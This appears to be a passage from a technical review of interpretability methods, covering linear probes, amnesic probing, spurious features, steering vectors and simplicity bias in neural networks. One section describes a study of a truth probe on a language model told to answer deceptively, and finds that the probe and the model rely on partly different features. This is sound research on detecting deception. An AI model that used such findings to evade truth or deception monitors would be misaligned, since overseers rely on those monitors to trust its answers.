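The network is wrong whenever the background $s$ and the bird $c$ conflict, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. With the background removed, it is always right. Removing the background can't create a weight on the bird, so the network was already using $c$, but the background outweighed it. If the network hadn't been using the bird, its accuracy would have fallen to chance without the background.

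The bird affects the output even when the background stays the same. Replacing a gull with a sparrow on the same lake lowers the logit from 4 to 2, and the probability of "waterbird" from 98% to 88%. The model still answers "waterbird", so a test that counts only changed answers would miss the effect.

Kirichenko and colleagues made four comparisons between ordinary pictures and pictures of birds on grey backgrounds. The earlier result, for a network trained without minority examples, came from one of them.

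| Training images | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bird and background match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bird and background always match | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The correlation in the training data made a difference of more than 50 points on ordinary pictures and one point on grey ones. The network in the last row saw no backgrounds while it trained on the birds and still lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared, so not every error on ordinary pictures comes from a learned shortcut.

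Good performance on grey pictures doesn't prove that the bird affected the output on ordinary ones. A network could follow the background when there is one and the bird only when there isn't. Its scores could match those of a network that always uses the bird but gives the background more weight, even though the bird would have no effect on its output for ordinary pictures.

Under a fallback rule, the whole picture would have the same logit as its background, regardless of the bird's logit. The additive logits described earlier make such a rule unlikely, and the whole picture's logit correlated more strongly with the bird's logit than with the background's.

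Fixed weights of 3 and 1 are still a simplification, because the relative influence of the bird and the background seems to vary from picture to picture. The researchers also trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Without minority examples, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, naming the bird and naming the background are the same task during training, so the two networks differ only by chance, assuming they were trained on the same pictures. If the background always determined the answer when it conflicted with the bird, the second network would have named every background correctly, but neither feature determined the answer consistently.

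The deletion test also assumes that whatever replaces the deleted part is neutral, but a network that has learned to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 may treat an empty area as a 1. If a blank area counts as $s=0.5$, the logit is $1.5+c$, which is 2.5 for one class and 0.5 for the other. Both are positive, so the network gives the same answer to every picture and its worst-group accuracy is 0%, as it would be if the network did not use $c$. With these weights, any blank that counts for more than a third of a real background has this effect.

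Comparing logits within pairs avoids the problem, because the logit for $c=+1$ minus the logit for $c=-1$ is 2 whatever the blank contributes, and would be 0 if the network ignored $c$. Kirichenko and colleagues instead fitted a linear probe to the intact images. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet the probe recovered the core feature well in two of three datasets. This shows that the networks represented the feature in those two datasets, but not whether they ignored it or the digit outweighed it.

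### Removing a feature from the activations

Nobody can remove the tense from a sentence, or the kind of bird from a photograph, without changing something else. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removes the feature from the network's representation instead.

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the feature from the representation $h$.
2. Remove the direction that the probe reads. For a feature with two values and probe weights $\theta$, the new representation is
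$$h'=\Big(I-\frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\Big)h,$$
which has no component along $\theta$.
3. Fit a new probe to the new representations. It usually succeeds, because correlated activations store the feature more than once. Remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe is at most one point better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Pass what is left to the rest of the network and compare its output with the original output.

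Elazar and colleagues compare the outputs before and after the removal by accuracy and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities. The divergence can detect a feature that is used but outweighed. For example, removing $c$ from $3s+c$ leaves $3s$, which gives the same answer as before for every picture, so accuracy doesn't change. The probabilities do change, with a divergence of 0.012 nats when bird and background match and 0.041 nats when they don't. For an unused feature, the divergence would be zero.

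One study tested six grammatical features in BERT by removing the directions that encode each one from the final layer and measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT predicted it 94% of the time. As a control, the study removed the same number of random directions.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
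|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes find phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, but removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt performance much more than removing random directions did. Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance (a rank correlation of about 0.09). With only six features, however, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant.

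The researchers also conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words, but the control gives little support for this. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing 738 random directions lowers word-prediction accuracy by 82 points, compared with 87 points for the directions that encode grammatical relations.

The result for phrases holds only for this layer and this use of BERT. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. They also repeated the experiment with the word to be predicted hidden from BERT, as in its training. Removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4, so the information seems to matter slightly in that setting.

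### Removing too little or too much

A removal experiment is informative only if it deletes the whole feature and nothing else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on amnesic probing for both requirements.

Removal can be incomplete because the procedure deletes only what a linear probe can find. If a layer holds $a$ and $b$ and the feature is their product, the first probe scores at chance, so the procedure stops without deleting anything. The next layer still computes $ab$, so the output doesn't change and the feature looks unused. Incomplete removal matters less at the layer before the classifier. Once no linear probe can do better than guessing there, the average representation is the same for every value of the feature, and so is the average logit, because the classifier is linear.

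Removing a feature can also damage others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed that a probe can put weight on correlated features even when it doesn't need them, so projecting out its direction damages them too. To control for this, Elazar and colleagues restore the deleted information by attaching a vector that encodes the feature's true value, then retrain the layers that follow. If word prediction recovers, the loss of that feature alone can explain the earlier drop in performance.

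Accuracy recovered to about 97% for coarse part of speech and both phrase features, above the original 94%. But 94% is too low a benchmark, because adding the true values to the undamaged representation and retraining also raised accuracy, by three to four points. Against the higher benchmark, accuracy is still about five points short for the 45 part-of-speech tags (92.7%) and more than twenty points short for grammatical relations (73.8%). Removing these two features evidently deleted other useful information too. Even full recovery doesn't prove that only the target feature was removed, since Elazar and colleagues concede that the retrained layers may make up for unrelated losses.

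The random-direction control is also lenient because activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the important ones. Removing directions that encode another real feature is a tougher comparison.

### Tasks that require the feature

Lasri and colleagues made that comparison in their study of grammatical number in BERT, using a task that requires the feature. When the verb is hidden in "The boy that holds the keys [...] to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", and only the number of "boy" determines which verb is correct. BERT was already known to do this well, so it must use number somewhere, but it was unclear whether it uses the particular directions that a probe finds.

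The researchers fitted separate probes for nouns, visible verbs and hidden verbs, and used the same repeated projection to remove grammatical number from one word at one layer. They then measured how much the network's accuracy in choosing the verb fell.

| Layer of the removal | Loss, removed from the noun | Loss, removed from the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 points | 1 point |
| 6 | 22 points | 1 point |
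| 8 | 4 points | 0 points |
| 9 | 0 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 0 points | 29 points |
| 11 | 0 points | 33 points |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by at most one point at any of these layers. A probe can read the noun's number almost perfectly from every layer, but from layer 9 onwards the prediction no longer depends on the number represented at the noun's position, because BERT has already passed the information on.

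In the tougher comparison, removing the verb's number directions from the noun did not lower accuracy, and neither did removing the noun's directions from the hidden verb. BERT encodes number differently for the two kinds of word. General damage to the representation would have lowered accuracy in these cases too.

The row for layer 8 shows that removing a feature can have no effect even when the network needs it. Grammatical number is readable at the hidden verb by that layer, but deleting it there does not lower accuracy, probably because later layers recover it from other words. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when Lasri and colleagues stopped the hidden verb from attending directly to the noun, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from doing so. Most of the information therefore passes through intermediate words.

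The same design would suit Waterbirds. A picture of a bird on a grey background can be classified only by the bird, so a network that scores 94% on such pictures uses some encoding of the bird. Deleting the directions that a balanced probe finds would show whether the network relies on them. If the background outweighs the bird in ordinary pictures, the deletion could change the logits there without changing accuracy, so the researcher would need to measure logits.

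### Wrong answers with the right one still readable

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) applies these distinctions to larger language models. Its prompts assign a word such as "apple" to one key and, after hundreds of tokens of filler, "banana" to another. After more filler, the model must give the first key's value. When models made errors on the harder versions, they usually named the wrong candidate, often because they favour the most recent one.

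On such errors in Qwen2.5-3B, with 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance among about 50 candidates. The researchers describe the answer as encoded but not used. They define the available information as $I(V;H)$, where $V$ is the correct value and $H$ the final hidden state, and the used information as $I(V;Y)$, where $Y$ is the model's choice among the candidates. The ratio $I(V;Y)/I(V;H)$ measures the fraction of the available information that the model uses.

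That ratio can't distinguish an unused feature from one that is used but outweighed by another. In balanced data, a network with logit $3s+c$ always answers according to $s$. Its choice carries 0 bits about $c$ while the representation carries 1 bit, so the ratio is zero even though $c$ shifts every logit. The correct word may likewise have contributed to the output here but been outweighed by the more recent word. Karim and colleagues already replace the correct word with a placeholder to estimate how often a model guesses right without it. Checking whether this replacement lowers the logit for "apple" would show whether the model was using the word.

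The 74% figure may also overstate what the hidden state contains. The probe was fitted on prompts the model answered wrongly, and if the model usually answered "banana", a probe could find "apple" by eliminating the word the model was about to produce. This would require information about which words appeared in the prompt, but not which key each belonged to. Sion (2026) ran into this problem in *Before the Choice* while probing for options a model had not chosen, because identifying the chosen option could reveal the other.

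### The features a truth probe reads

Tiwari and colleagues compared what a probe reads with what drives the output. Their model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, judged factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively, and they examined an existing linear probe for truth. They first broke the activations of one layer into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w$ the probe's weights, the probe's sensitivity to the feature is $|w^\top d_i|$. The model's own sensitivity is the average size of the gradient of

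$$\text{logit}(\text{True})-\text{logit}(\text{False})$$

with respect to the feature's activation.

The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features (11%), though that is nine times as many as expected by chance. The researchers then deleted groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting equally small groups changed 6% of the answers when only the probe ranked the features highly, and 1% when the features were random. The features that only the probe ranked highly affected the probe's score more than they affected the model.

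Part of this contrast follows from the selection, because only features with a large gradient with respect to the answer could be on both lists. The gap also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and deleted them on the other. Ranking by the probe's weights also ignores how strongly each feature is active, and a feature with a large weight that is hardly ever active has little effect on the probe or the model. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by weight and activation together, the share of changed answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%. The probe was therefore a better guide to the model than its weights alone were.

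Deleting the features changed the answers to 90 of 800 statements, and 86 of those changes were from "True" to "False". The features clearly influence the answer, but they might encode a tendency to answer "True" rather than whether the statement is true.

### Steering that no decoder can explain

Interventions can also succeed where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which push a language model towards a task. To make one for antonyms, he averaged the activations for prompts with worked examples of antonyms and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding the difference to the activations for a new word can make the model produce its antonym.

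Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier layer's activations to see which words the model would predict from them. The lens has no weights to train, so it can't learn the task itself. The tests covered 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, or 72 combinations. Nadaf counted steering as successful if it gave more than 10% correct answers, and the answer as decodable if it was among the lens's top ten words in more than 10% of cases at the best layer. In ten combinations, steering worked although the answer wasn't decodable at any layer. He had expected it to be common for the answer to be decodable but steering to fail, and this happened in three combinations.

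Small nonlinear probes, checked against a control task with random labels, decoded the answer in five of the ten cases. None of the decoders tested worked on the other five. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens first recovered answers at layers 28 to 32.

The timing suggests that the answer need not be present in the activations when the vector is added. The lens and the probes looked for the answer in activations from prompts without examples. The added vector probably specifies the task, and later layers can then compute the answer. Nadaf reaches a similar view, because the lens didn't decode even vectors with more than 90% accuracy into sensible words. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Nadaf cites earlier work in which steering acted through pathways that are otherwise dormant.

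A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a feature. In five combinations, several kinds of decoder found nothing, yet the model could produce the answer after a small push. According to Sion, a failed detection supports conclusions only about the instrument and the cases tested. Sion's probes for an unchosen option were right 52.1% of the time, where chance was 50%. Although the checks on the method's sensitivity had succeeded, Sion doesn't conclude that the models lack such representations.

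A failed probe on an early layer is weak evidence about the final answer, because later layers can still compute the feature, as with the product $ab$. But at the layer before the classifier, a feature that no linear probe can read can't shift the average logit. Changing the logit by steering at that layer doesn't show that the network uses the feature. If the last layer's weights are $w$, adding any vector $v$ changes the logit by $w^\top v$, even if no bird has ever moved the activations in that direction.

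## Testing whether a feature is missing

One successful probe on balanced data is enough to show that a feature can be read from a representation, but one failed probe is much weaker evidence that the feature is missing.

A probe may score low even when the feature is present, for at least three reasons. The probe may be too weak, as a linear probe is when the feature is the product of two activations. It may have been trained on too few examples. Or it may read the wrong layer, such as the pooled layer in which Chew and Wang found core and spurious features mixed.

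When a probe fails to find a feature, two controls help show whether the network lacks it. A positive control is a network known to have learned the feature. If the same probe finds the feature there, using the same layer and number of examples, the probe is less likely to be the reason for the failure elsewhere. A negative control is a network that cannot have learned the feature, such as an untrained one, and the probe's score on it serves as a baseline. The evidence that the feature is missing is good when the probe does well on the positive control but scores no better on the network being tested than on the negative control.

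### Dominoes

Dominoes images, which stack an easy picture on a harder one, are a common test case. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Every 0 sat above a car and every 1 above a truck, so a network could get the label from either half. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A single straight boundary nearly separates the digits, while the photographs need a more complicated one.

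To test which half of the image a trained network uses, one half of each test image is replaced with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which makes that half independent of the label. MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 all classified ordinary images perfectly. Randomising the digit shuffled their logits between the two classes, and randomising the photograph had no effect. A GoogLeNet trained to tell the cars from the trucks without digits reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

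An outweighed photograph would still have shifted the logits. Their distribution hardly changed, so the photograph was unused.

The networks used the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In a synthetic dataset, one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex features predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. When the data lacked the simple feature, the same kind of network learned the complex ones and reached 100%. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the Dominoes experiment with ten digits, ten kinds of photograph and a ResNet-18. The network's predictions matched the digit labels on about 99% of test images.

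These experiments concern outputs, so they show that the networks did not use the photographs. They leave open whether the representation contained them. Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem that bears on the representation, for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units and $d$ inputs. One input separates the classes linearly. Another separates them only with two cuts, because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. After training, the weights of each hidden unit $j$ on these two inputs satisfy

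$$|w_{1j}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt k},\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The weights on the harder input barely move from their random starting values, so training adds almost no information about that input compared with an untrained network. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network classifies with enough margin, so learning stops once the easy input is enough to reach that margin. The cross-entropy loss used in most image classifiers never quite reaches zero, so a network trained with it may still learn a little from the harder input.

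### The digits-only control

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the representation directly. They kept the 0 or 1 in the top half and used three kinds of bottom half: handwritten 7s and 9s (MNIST-MNIST), coats and dresses (MNIST-Fashion), and cars and trucks (MNIST-CIFAR). The bottom half always determined the label, and the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights, so the core feature could not have come from earlier training, and then fitted a logistic regression to its representation of balanced held-out images.

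The probe recovered the core feature well on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion at 100% correlation, where the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%. At 95% and 99% correlation, it recovered the feature well on all three datasets and was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

The scores at 100% alone suggest that the networks had learned to tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses. But Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a negative control, in which they trained a network on only the top halves, so that it learned only 0s and 1s, and then refitted its last layer on balanced images with both halves.

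| Dataset | Digits-only control | Trained on both halves, 100% correlation | Verdict on the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 92.5% | 99% | Learned |
| MNIST-Fashion | 92.1% | About the same as the control | Readable, but no evidence of learning |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 61.4% | About the same as the control | Missing, as far as a linear probe can tell |

On MNIST-MNIST, training on both halves cut the error from 7.5% to about 1%, so the network learned something about 7s and 9s that it could not have learned from 0s and 1s. Its last layer still followed the top digit. Randomising the bottom half and comparing logits would show whether the network's output ignored the bottom digit or the top digit outweighed it.

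On MNIST-Fashion, a probe accuracy of about 92% is no evidence that the network learned to tell coats from dresses, because a control network that had never seen clothing scored as high. Features that distinguish a round 0 from a narrow 1 may already help to distinguish a coat's outline from a dress's. The feature is missing under the definition used here, because training left the representation with no more of it than the control has. A developer could still refit the last layer and get a classifier that is right about 92% of the time.

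MNIST-CIFAR gives the best evidence that a core feature is missing. On the network trained at 100% correlation, the probe did little better than guessing, and no better than on the digits-only network. The networks trained at 95% and 99% correlation act as positive controls. The same kind of probe, reading the same layer, told cars from trucks almost as well as possible in those networks, so it probably didn't fail at 100% because it was too weak for the task or had too few examples. The network trained at 100% may still store the photographs in a nonlinear form, or an earlier layer may hold information that the last one has lost. A nonlinear probe and a probe on an earlier layer would test these possibilities.

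Kirichenko and colleagues write in the main part of their paper that networks represent the complex core feature even in the most challenging cases. Their control supports a narrower claim, which they make in the appendix, that when the correlation is below 100%, the networks learn a good representation that transfer from the digits can't explain. Adding an untrained ResNet-20 would show whether the 92.1% for clothing comes from learning digits or was available from random weights.

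### Coloured digits without a control

The same researchers report a similar result for ColorMNIST, where no such control exists. The five classes are pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), and each class has its own colour in a chosen share of the training images. Colours are random in the validation and test images. They trained a small convolutional network for five epochs.

| Training images in their class's colour | Worst group, original | Worst group, last layer retrained |
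|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the network learned the digits even where its original worst-group accuracy was 0%. Their only reference score is the ceiling of 94.5%. They report no probe scores for an untrained network or one trained on colour alone, so their results don't show what a probe would score on a network that had learned nothing about digits.

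The baseline for the 77.3% should be a probe on an untrained copy of the ColorMNIST network, not the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. Alain and Bengio's probe on an untrained network classified the ten MNIST digits with an error of only 2%. Their network and task were different, and colour makes the images harder to read, so the untrained copy might score anywhere from well below 77.3% to well above it. If it scores well below, training at perfect correlation taught the network about digits. If it scores well above, training made the digits harder to read. The result is enough to recommend retraining the last layer, but whether the network learned the feature is undecided until someone runs this control.

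### Features that training makes harder to read

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) included the comparison with untrained networks in *What shapes feature representations?*. Their main dataset contains images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of every combination. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-50 from random weights to classify one of the three features, using seven values of each feature. They then used linear probes to predict all three features from the frozen layers, on images in which the features were independent of each other.

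Probes could decode many features before any training. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, followed by shape and then texture. In a second dataset, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance among the 23 letters was 4.3%. An accuracy of 40% after training would therefore mean that training had made the letters less decodable, even though 40% is far above chance.

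When only one feature predicted the label, training made that feature easier to read, unless its score was already at the maximum. Training made the other features harder to read, though their scores stayed above chance. The results were more surprising for datasets in which two features both predicted the label perfectly, as the halves of a domino do at 100% correlation.

- With colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly readable after training. Shape was harder to read than in an untrained network, both in AlexNet (the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one) and in ResNet-50 after pooling.
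- With shape and texture, shape was the easier to read. Texture in AlexNet's last convolutional layer was harder to read than before training.

So the networks favoured the features that were easier to decode from an untrained network, and partly erased information that would have predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that checking an untrained network can predict, with little compute, which features a model might use.

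They also tested whether stronger probes could recover a suppressed feature. Each input was a string of 32 bits. One half contained an easy feature that a linear layer could extract, and the other contained a hard one, the exclusive-or of two bits. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. A small network preferred the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. A probe could reliably read the hard feature from the final hidden layer only when the network was using it. In an untrained network, the probe's accuracy on that feature was at chance.

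In this experiment, the three alternative explanations for a failed probe are less convincing than usual. Probes with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better than linear ones. The choice of layer could still explain the failure, because the researchers decoded only from the last hidden layer. Probes could still read individual input bits from that layer with about 80% accuracy, even when the bits came from a half of the input that did not help to predict the label. If the errors on two such bits are independent, combining the two readings gives the correct exclusive-or in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of cases. A network that has not learned the feature could thus still retain much of the information needed to compute it.

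Kirichenko and colleagues regard these datasets as constructed examples and argue that the core feature is well represented in many practical settings. The two groups also studied different conditions, since the hard feature in the binary task was wrong for one example in ten, whereas the core feature in Dominoes and Waterbirds determines the label exactly.

### When theory predicts a poorly learned core feature

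The reliability of the core feature is central to the theory of last-layer retraining in *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023). In its model, the label in the training data is a core signal $u$ plus noise of variance $\eta_{core}^2$, and the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance $\eta_{spu}^2$. In the test data, the spurious feature is only noise. A two-layer linear network learns from unlimited training data, and then its last layer is refit on test data.

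To make the training loss as small as possible, the network has to combine both features. The best share of weight on the core feature is

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2},$$

and the remaining $1-\alpha$ goes to the spurious one. Suppose that the representation is only one number wide and holds this mixture, $\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v$, where $v$ is the spurious feature. To recover the core signal, the refit has to multiply the number by $1/\alpha$, which also multiplies the spurious noise. The refitted error, relative to the lowest possible error, is then

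$$1+\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big)^2\frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2}=1+\frac{\eta_{core}^2}{\eta_{spu}^2}.$$

If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, the error is 25% above the minimum. If it has twice the standard deviation, the error is five times the minimum, although a refit that accepts a weaker core signal can do somewhat better. Ye and colleagues prove that the expression above is an upper bound for wider networks when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound that also grows with the ratio.

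For example, suppose doctors mislabel 10% of chest X-rays, but a hospital's metal token agrees with the recorded label in 98% of them. The token then predicts the recorded labels better than the disease does. The theory predicts that a network trained on these labels will represent the disease poorly, and that refitting its last layer on good data will only partly help.

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction by flipping labels on Dominoes images, using ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet. They compared a probe's accuracy before and after training on Dominoes, for 25 combinations of noise. Training raised the accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the core feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of training images, training raised the probe's worst-group accuracy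 by 1.8 points with clean labels. It lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points with 10% of the labels flipped, and was already lowering it with 6% flipped.

Keeping some of the pretrained features fixed during training prevented most of this loss. With 10% label noise on Waterbirds, the refitted worst-group accuracy was 87.6% after ordinary training and 92.4% when the researchers froze a quarter of the features before training. The pretrained network already contained the bird information, and ordinary training overwrote part of it.

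The theory gives no answer for Dominoes at 100% correlation, because both kinds of noise are zero and the ratio is undefined. It also treats the core and spurious features as equally easy to compute. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, analysed features of different difficulty. Let $\lambda$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Suppose the network first fits the spurious feature as well as possible, so that it gives the label probability $\lambda$ when the feature agrees with the label and $1-\lambda$ when it doesn't.

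With the cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the core weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. Averaged over the training data, this is $\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda=2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for a network that has learned nothing. The spurious feature therefore scales the pull towards the core feature by

$$4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

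This factor is 0.36 at a correlation of 90%, 0.19 at 95%, about 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. This is why one mismatched image in a hundred can make such a difference on MNIST-CIFAR. At 99% the network learns cars and trucks slowly, and at 100% learning them would not improve its fit once it has fully fitted the digit. In their own experiments with unlimited data, Qiu and colleagues found that a network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99%.

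The calculation assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first, but Qiu and colleagues show that a network can learn both features at once, especially when they are about equally complex. That may be why the MNIST-MNIST network learned 7s and 9s at 100% correlation, since telling them apart resembles recognising 0s and 1s much more than telling cars from trucks does.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the order of learning. The network learns the spurious feature faster in early training if

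$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$, in this formula, reflects how often the spurious feature goes with the label. At $\alpha=0.95$, the spurious feature wins if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong. The result covers only the start of training, so it predicts a delay and can't show that the core feature will still be missing at the end.

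### Separate sub-networks

Qiu and colleagues also looked for where a network stores each feature. Their inputs were strings of bits in which some positions determined the core feature and others the spurious one. The 100 hidden units of a trained network fell into two groups. Spurious units had larger weights on the spurious positions, and almost all of them stayed that way. Core units started with no focus and gradually put more weight on the core positions. Refitting the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious units.

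For image networks, where no one knows in advance which unit does what, they fitted one last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious one. Very few units had large weights in both. They take this as a sign that the last layer separates the two features, but say it is particularly difficult to prove that the sub-networks stay separate.

Chew and Wang found that most pooled channels responded to both halves of a composite image, which seems to conflict with this finding. Both results can be true, because a channel can respond to a digit and a photograph but help predict only one of them. Qiu and colleagues also refitted on bits using a penalty that favours few large weights, which can make two classifiers rely on different channels from a large overlapping set. The separation is therefore best established for the bit strings, where the researchers could inspect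 the weights directly.

If the sub-networks are separate, a network's size affects whether it learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that spurious units receive no gradient towards the core feature late in training. These units use up part of the network's capacity, so a small network may have too few other units left to learn the core feature.

### A combined test for dropped features

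In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) combined three measurements before concluding that a network had dropped a feature. The networks in the study learn by predicting their own next representation instead of a label, a method known as JEPA. In the main environment, a small patch in the corner of a 12-by-12-pixel image is in one of two states, and the agent earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the state. The state is random at each step, so it can't be predicted. Training the network to predict therefore doesn't push it to represent the state, even though the agent needs the state to choose the right action.

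The test has three parts.

1. A linear probe predicts the state of the patch from the frozen representation. Chance is 50%, and Pendharkar counts the feature as retained from 75%.
2. A small neural network estimates the mutual information between the representation and the patch. The maximum for a feature with two equally likely states is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats.
3. The effective rank measures how many directions the representation uses. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the matrix of representations, divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is $\exp\!\big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\big)$. It is 1 if the representation varies along one direction only, and $m$ if it varies equally along $m$ directions.

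The rank check distinguishes a network that has dropped one feature from one whose representation has collapsed and lost nearly everything. Pendharkar calls a feature selectively dropped only if the effective rank is above 5.

| What the network learned to do | Probe, corner patch | Information, nats | Probe, grid world | Information, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |
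| Predict its next representation | 51% | 0.00 | 51% | 0.02 |
| The same, given the agent's action | 52% | 0.00 | 61% | 0.16 |
| The same, favouring what the agent controls | 52% | 0.00 | 52% | 0.11 |
| The same, with reward labels | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |

In the corner-patch environment, the three measurements agree. For every network trained on prediction without rewards, the probe performed at chance, the information was zero, and the effective rank was between 38 and 42. Networks with the same encoder architecture trained on reconstruction or rewards served as positive controls, and showed that the probe and the estimator both work when the feature is present. Enlarging the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy on the prediction-only network only from 51% to 56%. Adding reward labels to just 2% of the steps raised accuracy to 77%.

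The probe and the information estimate are only partly independent tests. Both train a classifier or critic on the same vector and give a lower bound, so both could miss a feature that is hard to extract. The estimator is nonlinear, however, so it can detect information that a linear probe misses. In the grid world, the network that favoured controllable features had a probe accuracy of 52% but an estimated 0.11 nats, about a sixth of the maximum. The estimate varied by 0.09 between three runs, so it may be noise, but the case is open by Pendharkar's own standard of agreement between the two measures.

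Pendharkar does not report results for an untrained encoder. That control would show whether training on prediction failed to build the feature or erased one that random weights would have preserved. Erasure is plausible for a patch that always sits in the same corner, and Hermann and Lampinen's results show that training can erase such features.

The rank check also fails in the grid world. The networks that dropped the feature there had effective ranks of about 3, below the cut-off of 5, so the check would rule out calling the loss selective. But the network trained to reconstruct the images kept the feature perfectly with an effective rank of 3.3. Pendharkar concludes that the rank is low because the images are simple and does not indicate collapse. A cut-off chosen in one environment can therefore give the wrong answer in another, unless it is checked against the rank of a network that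 retains the feature there.
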